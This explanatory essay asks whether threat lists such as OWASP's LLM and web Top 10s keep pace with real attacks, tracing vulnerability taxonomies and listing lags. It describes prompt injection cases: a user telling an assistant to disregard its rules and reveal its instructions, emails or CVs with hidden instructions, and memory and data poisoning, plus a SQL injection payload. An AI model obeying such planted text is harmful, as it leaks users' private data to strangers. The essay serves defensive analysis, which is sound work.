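# Do threat lists for language model applications keep pace with real attacks?

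## What threat lists are and what keeping pace would mean

A threat list is a published catalogue of weaknesses, attack techniques or risks in software. Developers use these lists to decide what to defend, and auditors to decide what to check. Since 2023, some have covered applications built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP).

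The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It would not have made the top ten if the list were ranked by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The experts may be wrong, the incident record may be a poor guide to what attackers do, or the two may measure different things. To tell which, we need to know how these applications work and what each list counts.

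### Inside an email assistant

An email assistant might read a person's mailbox, answer questions about it and draft replies. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model itself has no access to the mailbox and no record of earlier conversations, so ordinary code around it supplies both.

For each request, the code assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant should and should not do, followed by the user's request. The code also searches the mailbox for relevant messages and adds them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The code may also add memory (notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions), and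 it describes the available tools, functions such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the code runs the function, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives an answer. An application that can use tools and act over several steps like this is called an agent.

Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article by a company that sells security testing, explains that the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool output all reach the model in one stream, with no enforced trust boundary between them. Web developers solved a similar security problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Models have no equivalent. Developers do train models to give the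 system prompt priority, but training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee tells the company's assistant to disregard its rules and show the instructions it was given.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user may do nothing unusual. For example, a stranger sends the user an email containing text meant for the assistant. When the user later asks for a summary of the day's mail, the code pastes in the stranger's message with the rest, and the model treats a sentence in it as an order. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* also mentions web pages, documents and tickets as carriers. The harm depends largely on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only read mail might produce a misleading summary, while one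 that can also send mail might pass private messages to the stranger. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Respan illustrates it with nearly the same case, an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it.

Data poisoning, in its original sense, happens earlier, during training. Suppose the company periodically retrains its model on employees' mail and corrections. This is realistic, since *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, includes retraining on operational data in its general picture of an AI system. Someone who slips doctored examples into that data can change the model's behaviour for every user, and the model's input may contain nothing hostile when it later misbehaves.

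Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from injection, which happens during use. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry has since widened poisoning to cover any point where data is ingested, transformed, retrieved or reused. Under this definition, a planted email that sits in the search index until the assistant retrieves it could count as poisoning, indirect prompt injection, or both. A rough test is whether the planted text contains an instruction. An email that tells the assistant to forward a file is an injection, while one that only states a false account number for a supplier is better described as poisoning.

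The meaning of prompt injection has also changed. SC Media describes OWASP's 2023 definition as close to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. It describes the 2025 definition as considerably broader, including indirect injection and RAG. Two editions can therefore use the same heading for different attacks, which makes them harder to compare.

### Weakness, vulnerability, technique, risk, incident

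Security people use these five words for different things, and much confusion about threat lists comes from swapping one for another.

A weakness is a type of flaw that can recur in many products, such as the missing boundary between instructions and data. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one product, such as a version of an email assistant that forwards files when an incoming message tells it to. An attack technique is what the attacker does, such as planting that instruction in a message. Risk is a judgement about how likely the harm is and how bad it would be for a particular person or organization. The same vulnerability can pose a much greater risk to a bank whose assistant can make payments than to a bookshop whose assistant sorts newsletters. An incident is a recorded event in which a system was attacked or caused harm.

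Counts of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents can differ widely. The vulnerability database GCVE links 10,775 vulnerabilities to a single weakness, the general class of injection flaws. One of those vulnerabilities is a bug in one model of Edimax network device. The number of incidents per vulnerability also varies. A researcher may report a flaw that the maker fixes before anyone exploits it, or criminals may use one flaw against thousands of victims.

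### What each list catalogues

| List | What one entry is | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | a vulnerability in a particular product | the CVE Program, with MITRE as secretariat |
| CWE | a weakness | MITRE |
| OWASP web Top 10 | a ranked class of risk in web applications | OWASP |
| ATT&CK | a technique used against computer networks | MITRE |
| ATLAS | a technique used against AI systems | MITRE |
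| OWASP LLM list | a ranked risk where a model is part of an application | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| OWASP agentic list | a ranked risk where a model acts through tools | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| NIST AI 100-2 | a class of attack on machine learning | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

MITRE is an American nonprofit that does research for the federal government. The lists differ most in how items are added, which determines what readers can infer from whether a list includes an attack.

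The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program delegates the assignment of CVE numbers to partner organisations, many of which make the products concerned. At its 25th anniversary it had more than 400 such partners in 40 countries. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require them to judge whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability, defined as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. Behaviour with no security impact should not qualify, and the ability to get around an inherently imperfect detection technique generally should not either. On a plain reading, a new phrasing that gets past an email assistant's injection filter might therefore not receive a CVE number, even if it works. Even with these exclusions, the program had added more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and was forecast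 to reach 96,000 for the year, with AI-assisted research driving the growth, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*.

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a list of flaw types. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) label CVE records with CWE identifiers from a subset of the list, which lets researchers count vulnerabilities by type.

ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour rather than flaws, and sorts it into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods for reaching them). ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI systems, and Kiribuchi and colleagues stress that it ties its techniques to documented examples. Neither catalogue ranks its entries. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared a version of ATLAS with their own classes. That version listed prompt injection, jailbreaking, extracting a system prompt and poisoning a RAG store as separate techniques,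 while they classed all four as prompt injection.

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy, a list that sorts its items by a stated rule. It draws on the research literature (the 2025 edition has over 400 references), so it can include attacks that have never had a victim. NIST sorts first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, so one attack can appear in several places. Kiribuchi and colleagues, for instance, interpret indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" as the same attack with different objectives.

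The OWASP lists are rankings. For the web Top 10, Respan reports, the current edition draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications. The LLM list began as a vote among practitioners. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, an unofficial analysis by two of the project's leaders, describe how the 2026 edition started from 20 candidate risks and gave the record of past incidents a quarter of the weight, leaving three quarters to the vote. The resulting order, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* sets it out, is:

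1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up a victim's costs or exhausting a service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and the like)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The agentic list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, came out in December 2025. It credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, and it names incidents or demonstrated attacks for most of its ten entries. For the first entry, agent goal hijack, it cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data.

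OWASP separates its two AI lists by the model's role. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call and memory it carries between sessions. The email assistant falls under both lists, as do many real incidents, and OWASP advises reading both.

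### Four tests

"Keeping pace" can mean at least four things, and a list may do well on one and badly on another.

**Lag** is the time from the first public description of an attack to its entry in a given list. Some lag comes from the publishing schedule. OWASP dated its 2025 LLM list November 2024 and the next edition August 2026, so an attack first described in December 2024 could not appear in a new edition for about twenty months, however quickly the editors noticed it.

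**Coverage** is the share of real attacks that fit a class on the list. It is the easiest test to game, since a list with only one entry, "attacks on the application", would have complete coverage but be useless.

**Weight** means that an item's rank matches its importance. It applies only to ranked lists, and judging it requires a measure of importance from outside the list. That measure could be frequency, the harm done, or the harm that would follow if people stopped defending. OWASP relies on the third to explain the mismatch between prompt injection's rank and its low count in public data. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", OWASP writes in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, calling this a defence effect. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a low count alone is equally consistent with criminals seldom finding the attack worth the trouble.

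A class has enough **resolution** if it is specific enough to guide a defence. If two attacks in the same class need different countermeasures, a developer who knows only the class cannot tell which countermeasure to build.

Memory poisoning is a good example of how a list can do better on one of these tests than on another. In such an attack, a stranger's email gets the assistant to save a false note in its memory. Weeks later, the note influences a reply in a session where nobody opens that email. According to Respan, the prompt injection entry in the 2026 LLM list counts persistent memory among the routes by which an injection can arrive, so the list passes on coverage, but I think it does worse on resolution.

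A developer who sees only "prompt injection" will probably think of screening inputs and limiting tools. Both help, but defending against this attack also means controlling what the assistant may write to memory, recording where each note came from, and providing a way to delete bad notes.

Lambros and Wilson report that the practitioners who voted on the 2026 list ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth among the 20 candidates, but the working group left it out of the published ten. The agentic list has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning, so it meets both criteria.

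OWASP added no new categories in 2026 because, it said, thin ones would have splintered the list for no gain. That is a fair point for a list with only ten places, and OWASP has long made the same trade-off in its web list. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) counted over 32 CWE weaknesses under the web list's single injection class, and a developer who needed to tell them apart could look them up in CWE. The LLM list also has mappings to CWE, ATLAS and NIST's work, which OWASP (2026) says it expanded for the new edition. Such mappings can give a developer the detail that a coarse ranking leaves out, provided that the finer catalogue already has the class and the developer follows the link.

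## What a classification of attacks can and cannot capture

Linking one list to another helps only if different people put the same attack in the same class. Researchers have tried to devise such classes since the 1970s, starting with flaws in operating systems, but scheme after scheme has had trouble achieving that consistency.

### Sorting flaws

Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) examined three operating systems for the RISOS project and, in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, divided operating system flaws into seven categories. One is incomplete parameter validation, where the system does not thoroughly check what a user's program passes to it. In their example, a program loads an instruction into a register (a small store inside the processor) and asks the system for a service, so the system saves the register's contents in its own memory. The program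 then makes another request and supplies the address of the saved instruction where the system expects the address of one of its own routines. The system jumps there and gives the user control of the machine.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 published flaws and sorted each by how it entered the system, when it entered and where in the system it is located. Of the 50, 22 entered during requirements, specification or design, and 15 in the source code. Such counts were meant to help people decide where to direct effort. If most flaws are accidents, more code review should help, but if saboteurs planted most of them, an employer would do better to vet its programmers. Landwehr and colleagues acknowledged that the classes were not neutral, writing that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe" that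 its specimens come from.

A classification of flaws is usually expected to be exclusive (no flaw fits two classes), exhaustive (every flaw fits one) and repeatable (different people classify the same flaw the same way). Landwehr and colleagues aimed for exclusive and exhaustive classes where they could, but acknowledged that they often could not achieve this at the finer levels. *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Krsul's 1998 doctoral thesis, sets out conditions for repeatability. Classifiers must be able to observe the feature they sort by in the flaw itself, rather than deduce it, and must have a set procedure for extracting it. The feature's value must be unambiguous, and independent observers must agree on it. Krsul also wanted classifications to explain and predict, as chemists used the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements.

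Few schemes put every fault in exactly one class. Taimur Aslam proposed a scheme in 1995 to organise a vulnerability database, and Aslam, Krsul and Spafford refined it a year later in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults*. They objected that RISOS could place one fault in several categories and that Landwehr and colleagues gave no clear criteria for sorting, so they wrote a series of yes-or-no questions for each class. Yet one of their own examples seems to fit two classes. The SunOS operating system kept a list of computers allowed to use its files. When an entry was too long, a buffer overflowed and the system admitted computers it should have refused. This is a boundary error because a fixed-size data structure overflowed, but it is also an origin validation error because the system accepted an unauthorised party.

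In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) showed that taxonomies can be ambiguous, using two flaws that a classifier could place in more than one way under RISOS, Aslam's scheme and another scheme from the 1970s. Krsul found a gap in a taxonomy of Bishop's that sorts flaws partly by when they arose. If a flaw exists only in versions 1.1 and 3.1 of a program, perhaps because a programmer fixed it and a later change brought it back, it fits none of the classes on a strict reading of the definitions. Krsul's own scheme is based on the assumptions programmers make about the environment their software runs in. In *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions*, Bazaz and Arthur rated it among the best schemes but also found it ambiguous, because its definitions don't settle whether some items are objects or attributes of objects.

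Better definitions would fix some of this, but probably not all. Landwehr and colleagues describe a case in which a programmer plants a Trojan horse (a program that does something useful while abusing its user's rights) that leaks data through a channel the designers never intended for communication. The programmer planted the first flaw on purpose and the designers left the second by accident, so putting the whole case in a single class would leave out one of them.

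### Why CVE numbers flaws without classifying them

The founders of CVE, the numbered list of vulnerabilities, avoided the argument because they had a more urgent problem. MITRE was using security tools from several vendors, each with its own database and its own names for the same flaws. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, tried to count the known flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One tool had 13 tests for them, all citing the same 6 public advisories. Another company's database returned 20 entries and a third company's only 4, so nobody could tell how many flaws there were. Translating directly between *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, or 190 for 20 databases, compared with 20 if each database maps to one common list.

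Mann and Christey argued that the field could not yet agree on classes but knew enough to make a list, in which each entry would need only a unique name and a distinguishing description. They compared the field to chemistry in 1787, when Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his table. That May, a member of the group reviewing CVE, signing as mike (1999), wrote more bluntly in *The nomenclature process in other fields* that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do".

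Even a plain list requires some judgement, because it needs a rule for when to count two flaws as one. Mann and Christey chose entries narrower than "buffer overflow" but broader than each fault in each piece of software, which was roughly the level of detail that existing tools already used.

Classes of vulnerabilities came later and were drawn partly from the CVE list itself. *Java Components Vulnerabilities* (Parrend and Frénot, 2007) describes PLOVER, a classification whose 300 entries condense 1,400 vulnerabilities from CVE. It also explains that top-ten lists appeared alongside the long catalogues because developers and code auditors could not remember the catalogues. A top ten is largely a memory aid, so overlap between its classes does little harm, but it does more when people count incidents by class.

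### Do classes based on causes last longer?

A classification can group attacks by root cause, by the attacker's technique or by consequence. The argument for grouping by cause is that attackers can change their technique at will, while a cause persists until somebody redesigns the system. Derbyshire, Green and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Cyber Security Attack Taxonomies*, questioned the usefulness of attack taxonomies because techniques and targets had been changing so fast. Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, focused on causes and broke each vulnerability down into "primitive conditions". He hypothesized that preventing these conditions would also prevent vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

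The 1976 RISOS categories lend this some support. One of them, asynchronous validation, fits a flaw that Aslam and colleagues described twenty years later in different software, the Unix terminal program xterm. Xterm checked whether a user was allowed to write to a log file and then started writing. Between the check and the write, the user could replace the log file with a link to the system's password file.

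However, *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a paper for people who build code-checking tools, called the suitable existing schemes "sadly out-of-date" and a poor match for flaws in modern software. The wording of a cause probably has a large effect on how long a category stays useful. Aslam and colleagues complained that the RISOS categories were too general for fine sorting, but that generality is likely why they still fit.

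Prompt injection is a useful test of a classification because its cause, the missing boundary between instructions and data, is well understood, while attackers can vary nearly everything else. David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. An attacker can keep rewording that sentence, so a class defined by phrasing would be out of date almost at once. A class defined by consequence would need revising whenever developers connected models to new tools. A class defined by the missing boundary covers the CV, the planted email and future attacks with the same cause.

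OWASP widened its definition between 2023 and 2025, which supports the same conclusion. A definition based on cause would have included indirect injection from the start and arguably left out plain jailbreaking. When someone talks a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, the training that should have made the model refuse has failed. That person is not passing off instructions as data, since users are supposed to give instructions.

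The older cause-based schemes work less well. Bazaz and Arthur list the assumption that a program will not treat data in its memory as executable code, which sounds very close. But they tie each assumption to a resource such as memory or cryptography, and an email that sways a model never becomes executable code in their sense. Under RISOS or the scheme of Aslam and colleagues, a classifier would probably choose a category for unchecked input, which suggests that the programmer forgot a correct check that exists. A programmer can write such a check for a date field, but almost any sentence in an email may be legitimate. A developer who takes the label literally is therefore likely to end up blocking known bad phrases, an approach David C warns against.

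Knowing the cause does not help a developer much either, because the developer cannot add the missing boundary to the model. Bishop's idea of separate conditions is more practical. For an email assistant to leak a private message, a stranger's text has to reach the model and the model has to follow it. The assistant also needs a tool that can send mail, and its code has to run that tool without asking the user. The developer cannot guarantee that the model will ignore the stranger's text, but can remove the tool or require the user's approval.

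### The SQL injection analogy

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their data in a database. SQL is the language in which programs query such databases. Suppose a site looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks in this command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`

A visitor who types `Smith` gets the record for Smith. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the input closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's record. This happens because the database runs part of the input as a command when all of it should be treated as data.

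Developers who build on language models do something similar. As David C describes it, they join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. He accepts the resemblance. SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people load) all come from systems that execute data as instructions, and so does the register trick from 1976. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

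David C objects that the remedy for SQL injection has no equivalent in language models. A parameterised query sends input to the database separately from the command, so `x' OR '1'='1` is treated as an odd name that matches no customer. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no internal separation between commands and data for a developer to enforce. Training the model, marking passages as data and running software that looks for attacks only make an attack less likely to work.

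David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because people with years of experience in web security may expect a similar fix. He would rather they think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Abbott and colleagues gave an example in 1976 of a routine that properly checked requests that came directly from a user but not those passed on by another routine. A programmer can repair that routine by adding the missing check. Since no such repair exists for a model, David C advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do.

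He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

The name has a reasonable defence. A web developer who hears "injection" understands at once that outside text can take control of the application, and awareness among developers is the first step David C recommends. His own alternative also borrows from a flaw that programmers can fix, which is why he needs the word "inherently". He also bases his forecast on the history of SQL injection. He writes that those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites and few sites had protected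 themselves, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers add models to everything without planning for prompt injection.

The analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection holds for the cause, and perhaps for the history, but not for the remedy. A threat list can safely keep the name "prompt injection" if the entry also explains that there is no defence equivalent to the parameterised query.

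### Why incident counts do not measure danger

Even with perfect classes, the number of incidents on record would be a poor measure of danger. For successful attacks, it works out as:

**recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × detection rate × disclosure rate**

The success rate is the share of attempts that work. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that anyone notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of noticed attacks that somebody makes public. The harm already being done depends on the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, but the formula leaves out damage. Detection and disclosure depend largely on the victims.

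The figures in this table are invented. They compare a year of two attacks on email assistants.

| Invented figures | Hidden instructions in an email | Stolen password |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Noticed attacks | 100 | 320 |
| Disclosure rate | 5% | 50% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **5** | **160** |

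Attackers try hidden instructions 50 times as often as the other attack. Hidden instructions succeed in 1,000 cases, but the public record shows only 5 incidents, while the other attack succeeds in 400 cases and the record shows 160. A low detection rate is plausible for hidden instructions because forwarding a message, for example, is a routine action for an assistant. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. If operators did so and the detection rate doubled, the count would rise from 5 to 10 even if attackers did nothing differently.

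Defences also lower the count. Suppose developers' efforts to stop these attacks keep the success rate at 1%, and without those efforts it would be 10%, giving 10,000 successful attacks a year. OWASP invokes this effect of defences. But a rarely tried attack would also leave 5 records if it had 50 attempts, a 20% success rate, full detection and 50% disclosure. Telling the two cases apart requires separate evidence about the other terms, such as attempts visible in operators' logs or success rates from experiments.

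Landwehr and colleagues gave a similar warning about the 50 flaws they collected. They wrote that if a system was missing from the collection, in most cases nobody had tested it as thoroughly or documented its flaws as openly as had been done for the systems they cited.

A count by class also depends on the share of disclosed incidents that someone files under that class. Records often lack the detail needed to classify an incident. Krsul cites a classification of network attacks that sorted first by type of attacker, although only 0.8% of the attacks on record included that information. Overlapping classes also distort the count. When a planted email makes an assistant leak a file, one analyst may record prompt injection and another sensitive information disclosure. If analysts file half of these cases under each class, each count omits the other half.

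## How long earlier security lists took to include new attacks

The lag between an attack's first published description and its entry in a list is a more direct test of whether the list keeps up than incident counts are. Publication dates are easier to check, while incident counts depend heavily on who notices and reports attacks. OWASP's web Top 10 has a long enough history for this test, since its first edition came out in January 2003 and its eighth in November 2025.

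The table below covers six well-known attacks, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which came up earlier. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login cookie, so a forged payment order, for example, looks ordinary to a bank. Insecure deserialisation exploits programs that save objects from memory as a string of bytes and rebuild them later. If an attacker can alter the bytes, the program may run the attacker's code when it rebuilds the object. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose, often one behind the company's firewall. A software supply chain attack tampers with software that other people build on or install, such as a code library or an update.

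| Attack | First public description | First major use | First entry in the web Top 10 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | 2002, card numbers at the clothing company Guess | January 2003 | 4 years |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | October 2005, the Samy worm on MySpace | January 2003 | 3 years |
| CSRF | June 2001 | January 2008, home routers in Mexico | 2007 (removed in 2017) | 6 years |
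| Insecure deserialisation | 2006, or January 2015 for Java | November 2016, San Francisco's transit agency | November 2017 | 11 or 3 years |
| SSRF | July 2012 | March 2019, Capital One | September 2021 | 9 years |
| Supply chain attacks | 1984 | June 2017, NotPetya | 2013 in part, November 2025 in full | 41 years |

The listing dates are firm, but OWASP's documents do not record when each attack was first described or first used. The dates given for those are the conventional ones, and several are open to dispute. SQL injection is conventionally dated from an article in *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. Supply chain attacks are dated from a lecture in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a doctored compiler could plant a back door in the programs it built.

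For deserialisation, the lag depends heavily on the starting date. CWE had an entry for it by 2006, but it drew wide attention only in 2015, when Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence demonstrated how to exploit it in common Java software. The OWASP Top 10 added it in 2017, which is 11 years after the first date and under 3 after the second. The starting date is also unclear for CSRF. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Cross Site Request Forgery* (2007) called it "not a new attack", although that edition was the first to list it.

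The 2003 entries reveal little about how quickly OWASP added new attacks, because there was no earlier edition that could have included them. OWASP dates only from September 2001, and it released the 2021 edition in the week of its 20th anniversary (Strom, 2021, *Here are OWASP's top 10 vulnerabilities in 2021*). When the first list came out, OWASP said that some of the flaws on it had been "well understood for decades", according to InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities*. SQL injection had no heading of its own and came under "command injection flaws", which OWASP (2004) shortened to "injection flaws" a year later.

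Six cases are also too few to average, and all of them are attacks that turned out to matter. Researchers describe many attacks that criminals never take up, and a fair measure of OWASP's judgement would include the ones it rightly left out. But even with the dates most favourable to OWASP, each of the six took at least two and a half years to reach the list.

### How OWASP revises the web list

OWASP (2007) derived the ten classes in its 2007 edition from MITRE's figures on vulnerabilities reported in 2006. This method could add new attacks quickly. According to CGISecurity (2007), reports of PHP remote file inclusion, in which a website loads and runs an attacker's file, rose by 1,000 percent in 2006. OWASP ranked the attack third in the 2007 edition.

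The same method led OWASP to drop insecure configuration, which ranked only 29th in MITRE's data. It was back on the list by 2013, in fifth place, and rose to second in 2025. CVE records don't include individual companies' badly configured servers, so the low count probably didn't reflect how common the problem was on live websites.

For the 2017 edition, OWASP asked companies that test applications to submit their results, with an original deadline of July 2016, about 16 months before the edition appeared. It received more than 40 submissions and could use data from 23 contributors, covering about 114,000 applications (OWASP, 2017). It measured the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness. Counting all instances would have been misleading, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report one finding with a few examples.

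OWASP then scored each class from 1 to 3 on four factors and combined them:

**risk score = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) ÷ 3 × technical impact**

Deserialisation scored 1 for exploitability (difficult), 2 for prevalence, 2 for detectability and 3 for impact, which gives 5.0. Injection scored highest, at 8.0. A weakness that is easy to detect gets a higher score, presumably because attackers can find it easily too. But a weakness that testers struggle to find will have little data behind it and will also get a lower score. Insufficient logging scored 4.0 with a detectability of 1. With a detectability of 3, it would have scored 5.3, above deserialisation.

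The formula doesn't measure how many attackers are trying to exploit a flaw. OWASP acknowledged that its approach "does not take the likelihood of the threat agent into account" and left each organisation to assess that itself. The web list therefore mainly ranks flaws that testers find in applications, and it reflects what attackers do only to the extent that they exploit the same flaws.

Some people inside OWASP thought it was overstating the quality of its data. At the 2017 OWASP summit in London, Miessler told a session on data collection that project leaders, himself included, were spreading a false belief that they had good data and were doing science with it (Miessler, 2017, *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science*).

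Earlier editions of the OWASP Top 10 had limited contributors to about 30 types of weakness, but the 2021 data covered nearly 400, according to Dark Reading's *OWASP Reshuffles Its Top 10 List, Adds New Categories*. Under the old limit, a new type of flaw could be common and still not appear in the data.

OWASP explains in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) that some delay remains because test results describe the past. Researchers have to find a new kind of vulnerability and work out how to test for it, and then others have to build the test into their tools and processes. Years may pass before anyone can test for the weakness reliably at scale, and some weaknesses may never be testable this way. Since 2017, OWASP has therefore used a survey of practitioners to fill up to two of the ten places.

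Even with the survey, an edition still takes time to produce. In January 2024, OWASP (2025) announced that work was restarting on what it then called the Top Ten for 2024. MITRE dates the release candidate to 6 November 2025, almost 22 months later.

### Nine years for server-side request forgery

Many websites fetch an address on a user's behalf, for example to show a preview of a link. An attacker can supply an address inside the company's network. The firewall would block a request from the attacker but allows one from the server. The risk is greater on cloud servers because many can reach an address (169.254.169.254) that returns data about the server, sometimes including temporary credentials. Analysts widely believe this technique was used in 2019 to steal data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One.

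Researchers presented SSRF under that name at the Black Hat security conference in July 2012, and CWE added an entry for it the following year. Automated testing was harder because the revealing request goes from the server to another machine, so a scanner cannot always recognise SSRF from the website's reply. The scanner may need its own machine to receive that request. ZAP's *Alert Tag*, a page from the makers of a free web scanner, still labels the scanner's SSRF rule "beta".

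SSRF could have entered the list in 2017, five years after the conference talk. OWASP's editors named it among eight additional risks worth considering, but it was not among the top five categories in that year's survey. The next edition came almost four years later, after a delay from 2020 to 2021 that Contrast Security, a company whose staff worked on the 2021 list, attributes to the pandemic. That edition included SSRF, 26 months after Capital One disclosed its breach in July 2019.

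The gap between editions accounts for 46 months of the nine years and two months between the talk and the listing, or just over 40 percent. An interim edition after the breach might have shortened that gap, but better testing tools would not have.

The figures in OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) also do not fully fit its explanation that tests lag behind attacks. By 2021, contributors had tested about two thirds of the applications in the data for server-side request forgery (SSRF), which OWASP called above-average coverage, and found it in only 2.72 percent of those tested. Practitioners still ranked SSRF first in the survey, and OWASP argued that cloud services and more complex systems were making it more severe. Since tests already existed and found few cases, the survey mainly changed how much weight SSRF received.

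OWASP hoped that awareness would grow and that a later edition could merge SSRF into a larger class. In 2025, OWASP merged SSRF into broken access control, after only one edition in which SSRF had its own heading.

### How the experts' choices turned out

OWASP made its best early judgment about cross-site request forgery (CSRF) in 2007, before it had a survey. CSRF was 36th in MITRE's data, but OWASP ranked it fifth because it believed the attack was more common than the data implied. MITRE had also marked CSRF as one to watch, although it made up less than 0.1 percent of reported bugs. Three years later, OWASP's *Top 10 2010-A5-Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* (2010) rated it "widespread".

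By 2017, testers were finding CSRF in only 5 percent of applications, and OWASP removed it from the list, noting that many web frameworks included defences against it. OWASP's earlier decision to list CSRF looks right, and it came before the router attacks in Mexico. The listing may have encouraged framework makers to add those defences, but the figures can't establish that.

The attacks added through the survey reached the list later relative to their use. Deserialisation entered the Top 10 in November 2017, when the problem was already common, so a developer who relied on the list would have learned of it late. Veracode's *OWASP Top 10 Updated 2017* (2017) found that 53.3 percent of Java applications used a version of one popular library with a deserialisation flaw, up from 49 percent a year earlier. Some of these applications may not have been open to attack, because an attack also requires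 the application to rebuild data from an untrusted source.

OWASP took longest to include supply chain attacks. The 2013 list had a class for components with known vulnerabilities, which covered developers who used outdated libraries but not attackers who slipped malicious code into new ones. Attackers spread the destructive NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and hid code in updates from the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. The 2021 edition partly covered these attacks with a class for failures to verify software and data. In 2025, OWASP widened the components class to cover the whole supply chain, including the systems that build and distribute software. A columnist in SC Media called the change "long-overdue".

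OWASP's explanation fits supply chain failures better than it fit SSRF. Supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences in the 2025 test data, which OWASP attributed to the difficulty of testing for them, but half of the survey's respondents ranked them first, according to Socket (2025), a company that sells supply chain security. The new class is still hard to use for detailed work. MITRE notes that the class includes high-level CWE entries that CWE discourages people from using for mapping, and plans to improve the mappings with OWASP.

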